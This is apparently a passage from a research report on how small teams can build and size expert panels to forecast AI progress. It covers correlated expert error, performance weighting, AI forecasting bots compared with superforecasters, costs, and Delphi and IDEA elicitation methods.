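mean squared error = *b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

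Only the part divided by *n* shrinks as the panel grows. The rest, *b*² + *rs*², is the *shared error*, and it stays the same however many experts the team adds. With no bias and a variance of 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | Equivalent number of independent experts at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2.3 |
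| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.604 | 3.3 |

The last column comes from *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) traces this formula to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. That number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.3, no panel is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent experts.

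Bias makes extra experts even less useful. Suppose each expert's errors have a standard deviation of ten years, the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, and their dates are on average five years too late. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 7.9 years for ten experts and 7.5 years for a hundred. Five experts without the bias would have a typical error of 6.6 years. If up-to-date indicators can remove the bias, they will reduce the error more than adding 90 experts would.

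### How much error do experts share?

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with a total of 698 experts on subjects such as volcanoes and climate. For each question, he noted where the true value fell in each expert's range of forecasts. If it fell near the top of everyone's range, they had all guessed too low. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. At that correlation, ten experts are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than 2.6.

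Broomell and Budescu list much higher correlations from earlier studies, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economics. But these are correlations between experts' judgements, so they can't be used in the formula, which needs correlations between errors. Two very good forecasters' judgements will correlate strongly because both are near the truth, even if their small errors are uncorrelated.

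The correlation between experts may well be higher for AI forecasts than Cooke's 0.39, because AI experts read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. Nearly all of LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, for example, were too low.

A team can detect its experts' shared error only by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, and it needs outcomes on many questions to estimate *r*. The amount of disagreement among the experts doesn't indicate shared error, because the expected variance of forecasts within a panel is *s*²(1 − *r*), which includes neither the bias nor the shared part of the variance.

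### Tests with real panels

*Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (Ashton and Ashton, 1985) tested panel size with 13 executives, managers and sales staff at the publisher of *Time* magazine. Each made 42 forecasts of the magazine's yearly advertising pages, using real figures from 1965 to 1978 with the years hidden. The researchers averaged the forecasts from every possible combination of the 13 people.

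| People averaged | Average error | Error of the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| 13 | 7.2% | — |

The first five people provided 85% of the total improvement. Going from five to ten hardly changed the average error, but it made the error from an unlucky choice of panel much smaller. Some of that reduction is artificial, because any two groups of ten drawn from 13 people share at least seven members.

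Evidence from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, is closer to AI forecasting but harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* compares Brier scores on 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. It uses the scores from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before much news had arrived. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 better to 0.002 worse. Taken at face value, the 0.012 estimate implies that going from 8 forecasters to 128 would lower the score by about 0.05.

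Popular questions may be easier, so Rethink Priorities also measured accuracy on the same questions as more people joined. Across 163 questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of a larger crowd, because later forecasters could have seen newer information. The author concluded that he would trust a forecast from ten people about as much as one from 30.

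In Cooke's 40 panels, larger panels tended to have better-calibrated experts, but also larger percentage errors when he averaged the experts' best guesses. The relationships were weak, and the panels answered different questions, so larger panels may have had harder ones. Even so, a few enormous errors can make an average of best guesses useless, and the formula doesn't allow for this because it assumes that errors have a stable variance. If nine experts expect an event in ten years and a tenth expects it in 1,000, the mean is 109 years.

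*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) recommends combining experts' probability distributions instead of averaging their best guesses. This matters much more for forecasts of dates, investment and revenue, which have no upper limit, than for forecasts of probabilities, where an expert can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points.

### Experts who make different mistakes

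Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 model by Robin Hogarth in which a new expert can improve a panel by being accurate or by being different from the existing members. His formula measures how well the average of *n* experts tracks the truth:

correlation of the average with the truth = *v*√*n* / √[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]

If the typical correlation is 0.5 between one expert's forecasts and the truth, and 0.3 between two experts' forecasts, the average of ten experts' forecasts has a correlation of 0.82 with the truth. Adding more experts cannot raise this above 0.91.

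Under the error formula, adding a less accurate outsider can reduce error more than adding another good insider. Suppose five experts' errors each have a variance of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.3, which gives their average forecast a mean squared error of 0.44. Adding a sixth expert with an error variance of 0.5 and the same correlations lowers this to 0.38. Adding instead someone with a variance of 1.5, but whose errors are uncorrelated with everyone else's, lowers it to 0.35.

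Adding experts from a second community can reduce error more than adding experts from the first. Suppose each expert's forecast has a mean squared error of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a community and 0.1 between two communities. The average forecast of ten experts from one community has an error of 0.55, and adding more of them can't bring it below 0.50. Four experts, two from each community, have an error of 0.43. A team forecasting the automation of AI research could therefore look for people who learn from different evidence, such as someone who trains models, a chip analyst, an economist who studies adoption and an academic who tests AI agents.

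Demographic variety is a poor substitute for this. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* describes a study by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett in which people predicted things such as football scores and votes for presidential candidates. The researchers averaged the answers of randomly selected groups of eight and found that groups with more diverse backgrounds or ways of thinking were only marginally more accurate. People's backgrounds don't reliably show how much their knowledge overlaps. People of different ages and religions, for example, can rely on the same news report.

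Cooke also found that panels whose experts disagreed more about whether the true value would be high or low tended to be better calibrated, but that their averaged best guesses were less accurate. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to invite someone. A contrarian with no evidence adds variance and may make the panel worse unless her errors partly cancel the others'.

Giving every expert the same indicator sheet makes their errors more correlated, but it can still help. If the sheet raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers each expert's error variance from 1 to 0.6, the error variance of ten experts' average forecast falls from 0.37 to 0.33. The sheet has to be accurate, since an outdated figure could mislead all ten.

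### Small panels and unstable medians

LEAP's results show that a small panel's forecast depends considerably on who is in it. Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in forecasts into experts' disagreement with one another and each expert's own uncertainty. Across all the questions that asked for a range, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation and individual uncertainty for 49%.

On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. If a team drew a few of these experts at random, its own median could easily land in one of the outer quarters:

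| Experts drawn | Chance that their median is outside 9–30% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 11 | 7% |
| 21 | 1% |

For a panel of three, the median is below 9% whenever at least two experts come from the lowest quarter. The chance of this is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%, and the chance of a median above 30% is the same. Two teams with three experts each could therefore publish very different forecasts without either making a mistake. A team that repeated its survey with new experts might also report a change of opinion that never happened.

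A larger panel makes the median more stable, but it doesn't reduce each expert's uncertainty. When Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' full ranges on this question, the middle half of the result ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. A team that asks only for best guesses would miss much of this uncertainty, and asking for three values instead of one captures it with little extra effort.

Published advice on the size of Delphi panels varies too widely to be much help in choosing a number. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues found recommendations of 5–20, 15–60 and no more than 50. One source advised 15–30 people for panels with similar members, and another advised 5–10 for mixed panels. A review of 63 Delphi studies found panels ranging from fewer than ten people to more than 1,000. Some of these studies were done to produce a forecast, and others to get a large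 group to accept the result.

Belton and colleagues tested whether larger groups overload their members. They gave 252 people recruited online ten short-term questions, then showed them between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons and let them revise their own. The typical workload rating was 53 out of 100 and didn't depend on group size. At the largest size, people who saw more varied reasons rated the workload about seven points higher than people who saw similar reasons repeated. This suggests that a Delphi panel of 10 to 19 is manageable when the comments are short. However, the experiment didn't measure accuracy, and full technical arguments about AI would be harder to read than the short reasons it used.

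### Choosing the best forecasters

A team with a record of past forecasts could ask only its most accurate experts. Relying on only the best one is risky. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives an example. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005, but in the following six months he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

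Mannes and colleagues instead ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the estimates of the top few. They tested this on 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The average of three to six selected judges consistently beat the single best judge, and matched or beat the average of the whole group. Selection removes some of the weakest forecasters, and averaging protects against relying on someone who was merely lucky.

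Selecting a small group of top forecasters worked less well on Metaculus. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, selected the top 5 to 30 forecasters on each question by reputation. These groups never clearly beat the full crowd, and the top five did worse than the combined forecast of everyone else. The reputation score partly rewards frequent participation, so it may not have identified the most accurate forecasters. A small group's forecasts can also go out of date while a large crowd keeps posting new ones. The best results mostly came from Metaculus's own formula, which gives better forecasters more weight without discarding the rest and extremizes the result.

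Without a track record, a team has to rely on someone's opinion of who is good. Ashton and Ashton tested two ways of weighting forecasters at *Time*'s publisher. Weights based on job seniority made the forecasts worse than a simple average. Weights based on one experienced executive's ranking of his colleagues brought the full group's error below 6%, compared with 7.2% for equal weights. This was only one executive, and he had worked with the forecasters for at least six years, so an outsider's guess about famous AI researchers may be no better than seniority.

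### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* weights experts by their results on a test. Each expert answers *calibration questions* as well as the questions the team cares about. TU Delft's *2.2.1 Questions of interest and calibration questions* defines calibration questions as ones whose answers the people running the study already know. Questions whose answers become known soon afterwards can also work. For each question, the expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

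The first score, *statistical accuracy*, measures how well these probabilities match the results. The true value should fall between the expert's lowest and highest values about nine times in ten. If it does so for only five of ten questions, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would have only about a 0.2% chance of doing that badly. The full score also depends on how often the true value falls above and below the middle value. The second score, *informativeness*, is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The method multiplies the two scores to set the weights, and experts with very poor statistical accuracy may get no weight.

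Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration. To check whether weighting experts helped on new questions, the researchers set the weights using 80% of a study's calibration questions and scored the result on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split, which for ten questions means 45 splits. Panels weighted this way scored higher than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.6 times as high. The weighted panels gave narrower ranges but were slightly less well calibrated.

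The differences in performance between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which would change little if good performance were only luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance would produce two or three such studies.

Individual experts' weights can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the tests. Seven of those eight received no weight in some tests and all of it in others, depending on which questions were used to set the weights. Cooke created the method and his team ran this evaluation, but the data are public.

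Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges, which requires no weights. Simply averaging the experts' middle values typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the middle value of their equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using the middle value of the performance-weighted one. To find the equally weighted middle value, the team averages the experts' probabilities that the true value is below each possible number, then finds the number where that average reaches 50%. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, their middle values averaged 533, while the combined distribution's middle value was close to the true number, 200.

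### Are there good calibration questions for AI?

A team can find plenty of AI questions to score, since new benchmark scores, company revenue figures and survey data on AI use come out within months. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no AI questions, somewhat better than always answering 50%. It is harder to find questions that test the right skill.

Published figures make poor calibration questions because AI experts may remember them or look them up. A team can instead use figures due in the next three to six months, but it can't calculate any weights until those figures come out. The answers also need to depend on different causes, or one surprisingly strong model could make the experts who happened to predict it look far more skilled than they are. A good set might include two benchmark scores, one price, one revenue figure, one measure of adoption, one measure of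 computing capacity and a few results from the experts' own specialities.

The most serious doubt is whether accuracy over six months predicts accuracy over ten years. Murphy and colleagues planned to compare LEAP members' short-term accuracy with their long-term forecasts, but comparing it with long-term outcomes will take much longer. Cooke's out-of-sample tests don't settle the question either, because they applied the weights to other calibration questions from the same studies.

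Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For a small AI panel, performance weights seem worth trying for forecasts a year or two ahead if the team already has at least ten scored questions. For longer forecasts, equal weights are the safer choice, and the team can report a performance-weighted version alongside. In either case, the team should ask experts for ranges.

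### A forecast or a profile of the profession?

A panel that forecasts well may be a poor guide to what AI researchers think, because a team seeking accuracy should choose people with different knowledge, even if such people are rare in the profession. If 5% of AI researchers work on the newest models, a random sample of 20 would include one of them on average and would have a 36% chance of including none. A forecasting panel of ten might deliberately include three.

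To describe the profession's opinion, the team has to sample people at random, and it needs far more of them. If half of all AI researchers expect some event by 2030, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten respondents, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. These margins don't include nonresponse bias. Cooke and colleagues also want a sharp distinction between surveying opinion and measuring uncertainty, and they advise against mailing a questionnaire to a long list of experts for the second purpose.

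A small team that wants a forecast can therefore aim for eight to twelve experts from at least two or three communities, perhaps inviting a few more to allow for dropouts. Going from 10 to 20 experts lowers the typical error by only about 5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, so more people are worth recruiting mainly when they know something the first 10 don't. The number of interviews needed to collect experts' reasons is a separate question. The team should call the result the panel's forecast, and use a published survey for any claim about what AI researchers believe.

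## Can AI systems replace some of the experts?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on general questions that resolve within a few months, and they cost a few dollars per question. A small team can already use them for such questions. The case for replacing experts is much weaker for forecasts of AI progress, because these often extend years ahead and depend on information that AI companies keep private.

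### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that gives the model a series of steps to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a forecaster built by the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent documents and removes any that are irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

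Simpler designs also work. Metaculus runs bots that search the news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the five forecasts. The best of these bots placed 18th of 173 in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots. The prompt includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most subjects, but the same habit probably made superforecasters underestimate AI progress, so a team that borrows the prompt should reconsider that instruction.

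Language models can also give probabilities that contradict each other. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose probabilities for an event happening before and after a date don't add up to 100% when they should. One tournament winner reduced the problem by asking a model about related outcomes together, such as growth in winter and summer as well as in autumn.

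It is often hard to tell which piece of evidence produced a forecast. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method unrelated to the expert panel of that name, has the model judge each piece separately. A fixed formula then combines these judgements with a starting probability. Suppose the starting probability is 20%, or odds of 0.25. If one report triples the odds and another halves them, the new odds are 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. Without the first report the forecast would be 11%, so a reader can see how much depends on it. If the formula counted that report twice because two news articles repeated it, the forecast would rise to 53%. To avoid this, the method groups evidence from a common source and keeps one item from each group. Given the same evidence, it beat the usual approach on most measures of accuracy and calibration.

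### Accuracy on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a set of questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A program writes the *dataset questions* from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the comparison. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had also reached rough parity. The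 Forecasting Research Institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters who expected an early AI win also thought it wouldn't mean much in practice.

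Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than the price they were shown. None had clearly beaten it after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A system could therefore do very well by copying the price, which wouldn't help a team forecasting something that has no market.

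### Results from Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the old human baseline by having ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots. It combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, their *head-to-head score* is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

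| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest results (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the Pros' lead was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), though Pros still took the top four places when everyone competed individually.

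In spring, the two teams answered 99 of the same questions. The bots did slightly worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on numerical ones (+3.47). The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. The conditions also differed. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and may have seen newer information.

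AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the platform's ordinary users. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, finished third in spring 2026. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) regards the Cup as closer to an exhibition than a strict test, even though he works with Preseen and has no obvious reason to play down its results.

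### The cost of a forecast

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander asked an AI system whether a new initiative would halve the frequency of colds by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Bots can cost less. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, the makers of the top 15 bots reported spending about $1.40 per question, and the makers of bots in the bottom half about $0.50.

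The LEAP expert panel's payments work out to around $30 per expert per question, so ten experts would cost about $300 per question, before staff time. An AI system costs $8 per question, so a team could ask it 40 questions every month for $320, which makes frequent updates affordable.

The team may not need to build much. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, and Metaculus reports that the 11th-place bot's code is public, so anyone can copy it.

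### Helping human forecasters

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) tested whether an AI assistant improves people's forecasts. The researchers gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant to consult. The control group's assistant was an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. People who used either of two assistants built on a newer model were 24–28% more accurate than the control group.

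The researchers deliberately made one of the two newer assistants overconfident and told it to neglect base rates, but it still helped. When they excluded one unusual question, the better assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any numerical forecast to react to, or from thinking longer about the question.

The participants were not AI specialists, and the assistants used a model that is now very old. AI researchers might gain less from such assistants because they know more, or they might gain more because current systems are much better at finding evidence. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research, and that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one election question, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic.

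AI systems now forecast about as well as the Pros, so a team also needs to know whether an expert improves on the AI's forecast. The team can find out by scoring the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's revised estimate, as it would for changes to a statistical baseline.

### AI in Delphi panels

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about physical training. The model reproduced 95% of earlier expert panels' published conclusions. Its answers agreed in direction with senior experts' answers 95% of the time, but lacked their practical detail. The researchers then combined the model with panels of six experts.

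This test measures agreement, which doesn't show that the AI can forecast accurately. The published conclusions may have been in the model's training data, and none of the questions asked for a prediction that someone could later score. An AI panellist that repeats the common view also adds little to a panel that already holds it. In a Delphi study of AI progress, a small team should leave the AI's answer out of the group's median and label it as the AI's, so that the experts can respond to its reasons without mistaking it for a colleague's opinion.

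Using a model to summarise the comments between rounds is safer, because with ten experts the facilitator can read every original comment and check whether the summary has dropped a minority view. The check matters because a reason that only one expert gives may be the one the others most need to hear.

AI can also draft background papers, but people need to check them against the sources. Language models wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. The summary still wrongly describes "full automation of labor" in the 2023 survey of AI researchers as requiring economic deployment. The survey told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. A human may have introduced the mistake, but either way it would mislead a panel about why the survey's dates are so late.

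### Do the results carry over to AI progress?

The spring tournament's questions resolved between January and May 2026. Some concerned AI, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. A bot can often answer such a question well by checking the news and estimating how long filings usually take. Doing well on these questions doesn't show that it can judge whether AI will do most AI research by 2032. Long-range forecasts of AI can't be scored for years, just as nobody can score Alexander's forecast about colds until 2040.

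*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes several abilities that researchers still need to test. One is *conditional forecasting*, or estimating how likely one event is if another happens. When the institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They expected better measurements within a few months.

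A team can check an AI's conditional forecasts for contradictions, although consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Suppose a system forecasts a 20% chance that governments will limit training compute, and a 30% chance of automated AI research by 2032 with the limit and 50% without it. Its overall forecast for automated AI research by 2032 should then be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 46%. If its direct forecast is 35%, at least one of these forecasts is wrong.

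*Causal forecasting* is harder. Suppose automated AI research is more likely in futures where companies double their spending on compute. The extra spending may cause the progress, or companies may spend more because research is already going well. An AI system could try to separate these explanations by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can measure a decision's real effect by reloading a saved game, changing that decision and replaying the game many times. Success in the game would be encouraging, but the real world is more complicated.

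The third ability is forecasting AI progress itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that AI progress is a special problem for forecasters, and one surprising event isn't enough to tell whether they are right. But the 5% forecast fits the longer record of forecasts that were too low, and the AI systems underestimated progress just as the people did.

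### Leaks, shared errors and secrets

Testing an AI forecaster on past questions about AI can make it look more accurate than it is, because the model may have read the answers during training. Lee and colleagues blame this for some of the exaggerated claims from 2024, along with small samples and search results that included documents written after the event. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably fix the problem. The safest test uses questions that are still open, with the forecasts saved before the outcomes are known.

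Different AI systems may also share errors, as human experts do, because they are trained on much of the same text and search the same news. Bot makers try to reduce this problem by choosing models whose forecasts tend to differ. The open-source bot in 11th place includes Grok for this reason.

Adding weaker AI systems can make a combined forecast worse. In summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. A small forecasting project therefore has little reason to pay for more than three or four good systems.

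A public AI forecaster also lacks private knowledge from inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues think those companies are best placed to track how much AI speeds up their own research, and that outsiders' estimates would be far less reliable. For example, web searches could not have provided what METR learned in its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A company researcher may be unable to reveal what she has seen, but it can still influence the probability she gives.

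### Tasks to hand over now

A small team can already divide the work roughly like this:

| Task | AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term questions that public data can answer | Makes and updates the forecast | Write the question and check key sources |
| Reading papers and news | Finds and summarises them | Read the most important ones |
| Summarising a Delphi round | Writes the draft | Check it against the original comments |
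| Conditional questions | Gives estimates and reasons | Check for contradictions and make the forecast |
| Long-range AI targets | Gives a separate second opinion | Make the forecast |
| Private knowledge from AI companies | Helps prepare the interviews | Interview people and judge their claims |

For long-range targets, the team should publish the AI forecasts next to the panel's instead of averaging them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) similarly presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems on a general set of questions, along with the AI systems' rationales. The team should save each system's name and version, the date, the prompt and the sources it used, so that if the AI and panel forecasts differ widely, someone can check whether the AI missed something the experts know or found something they had overlooked.

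## How should a small team divide its time and money?

With 60 hours of experts' time, a team can ask 60 people for an hour each, 20 people for three hours or ten people for six. Ten or twelve people are usually best if they spend the extra hours on evidence that most of them haven't seen. If the smaller group would only think longer about what it already knows, a larger group does slightly better. The project should also be short, because an AI forecast can go out of date before the team publishes it.

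### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. It gave a random selection of its volunteers less than an hour of training and compared them with the rest. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that the trained group's Brier scores were 10–12% better in the first two years and 6–7% better in the last two. On the usual 0-to-1 scale (the project used 0 to 2), the largest improvement was from an average of about 0.195 to 0.17.

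The training covered averaging independent estimates, adjusting to new evidence, common biases and *comparison classes*, which are sets of similar past events that show how often something happens. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the others, though this may be because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. The lessons on political actors and institutions showed no benefit.

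More practice did not always help. Forecasters who returned for another year did no better, on average, than newcomers with the same training.

Chang and colleagues tested the training on political and economic questions, so its effect on AI researchers is unknown. It could make some forecasts worse, because the wrong comparison class leads people to expect slow change, as superforecasters did for AI. The training also takes an hour, which is a lot to ask of an expert who has agreed to give five. It makes more sense for the team's staff, who will write the baseline forecasts, and for a panel that will meet all year.

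### More frequent updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the same project's forecasters on 481 questions, half of which lasted less than three months. People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate:

| Forecasts per question | Predicted Brier score (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.195 |
| 1.7 | 0.18 |
| 2.8 | 0.165 |

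Each improvement of 0.015 is associated with about 1.6 times as many forecasts, so each further update adds less than the one before. This pattern is an assumption of the statistical model, but it is also consistent with the finding that the number of updates no longer had a significant link with accuracy among superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question.

Forecasters chose how often to update, so skill or enthusiasm could partly explain why frequent updaters were more accurate. But their first forecasts were no better than other people's, and their last ones were much better, which suggests that updating itself helped. Much of this gain probably came from news that arrived as the deadline approached, and a panel forecasting 2032 will get less of that news in its first year.

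The best forecasters also made smaller changes to their forecasts, but a team shouldn't tell its experts to do the same. Forecasters who made small changes mostly had good first forecasts, which needed little correction. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with changes 20–30% larger, the average score improved by only 0.3%. Training seems to produce the habit without an instruction, since the trained group went on to make smaller, more frequent changes, according to Scientific American.

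An update takes little time. If 12 experts each spend 15 minutes reviewing their last answer and a few new facts, the total is three hours of expert time.

### How a Delphi round works

Suppose a team asks ten experts for the probability that an AI agent will train a large language model without human help by the end of 2028. Each expert privately sends the facilitator a number and two or three sentences of reasons. The median is 40%, and the middle half of the answers runs from 25% to 60%. The facilitator sends everyone these figures and all the reasons, without names. One expert, who answered 85%, wrote that agents already do each step separately. Another, who answered 10%, wrote that long training runs fail in ways no agent has learned to repair. The experts read all this and privately answer again. After the last round, the team takes the median or the mean.

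Anonymity lets people change their minds without losing face, and it stops a famous colleague from swaying the group. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, count 12 comparisons in which Delphi was more accurate than averaging the answers of people who never interacted, two in which it was less accurate and two ties. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and many of the experiments used students, sometimes with questions such as the diameter of Jupiter.

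Much of the benefit depends on sharing the reasons. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people only the group's averages, some only its reasons and some no feedback. Accuracy improved most among people who saw reasons. They changed their answers less than the others, but when they did, the new answers tended to be better. In other studies, groups that saw only averages did no better than people who simply answered the same question again.

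Accuracy gains level off after a few rounds. Rowe and Wright describe one study in which accuracy rose until the fourth round and another in which it rose until the third and then fell. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, two or three rounds are usually enough, and more experts drop out as the rounds continue. Answers tend to move closer together, but agreement doesn't show that the group has become more accurate. The team should therefore stop when the answers stop changing, even if the experts still disagree.

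Two rounds are probably enough for a forecast of AI progress. If experts have two weeks to answer and the team waits another week or two for late replies, each round takes three or four weeks. A third round would add nearly a month for a small and uncertain gain.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a two-round method with a discussion between the rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues designed it for projects with modest budgets (*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*), and a team can run it by email and video call.

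Experts first research the questions alone and make private estimates. For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. This order makes people consider the extremes before they give a best guess. The facilitator shows everyone's answers on a chart under code names and leads a discussion about why the answers differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the team averages these second estimates.

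For a quantity such as revenue, experts also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The team can then convert all the ranges to the same level of confidence. If *L* is the lowest value, *B* the best guess, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the common level, then:

new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* / *C*

The upper limit works the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess is $100 billion and she is 50% sure that the answer lies between $80 billion and $150 billion. At 80% confidence, her range becomes $68 billion to $180 billion. She sees the new range before the second round and can change it if it doesn't match what she believes.

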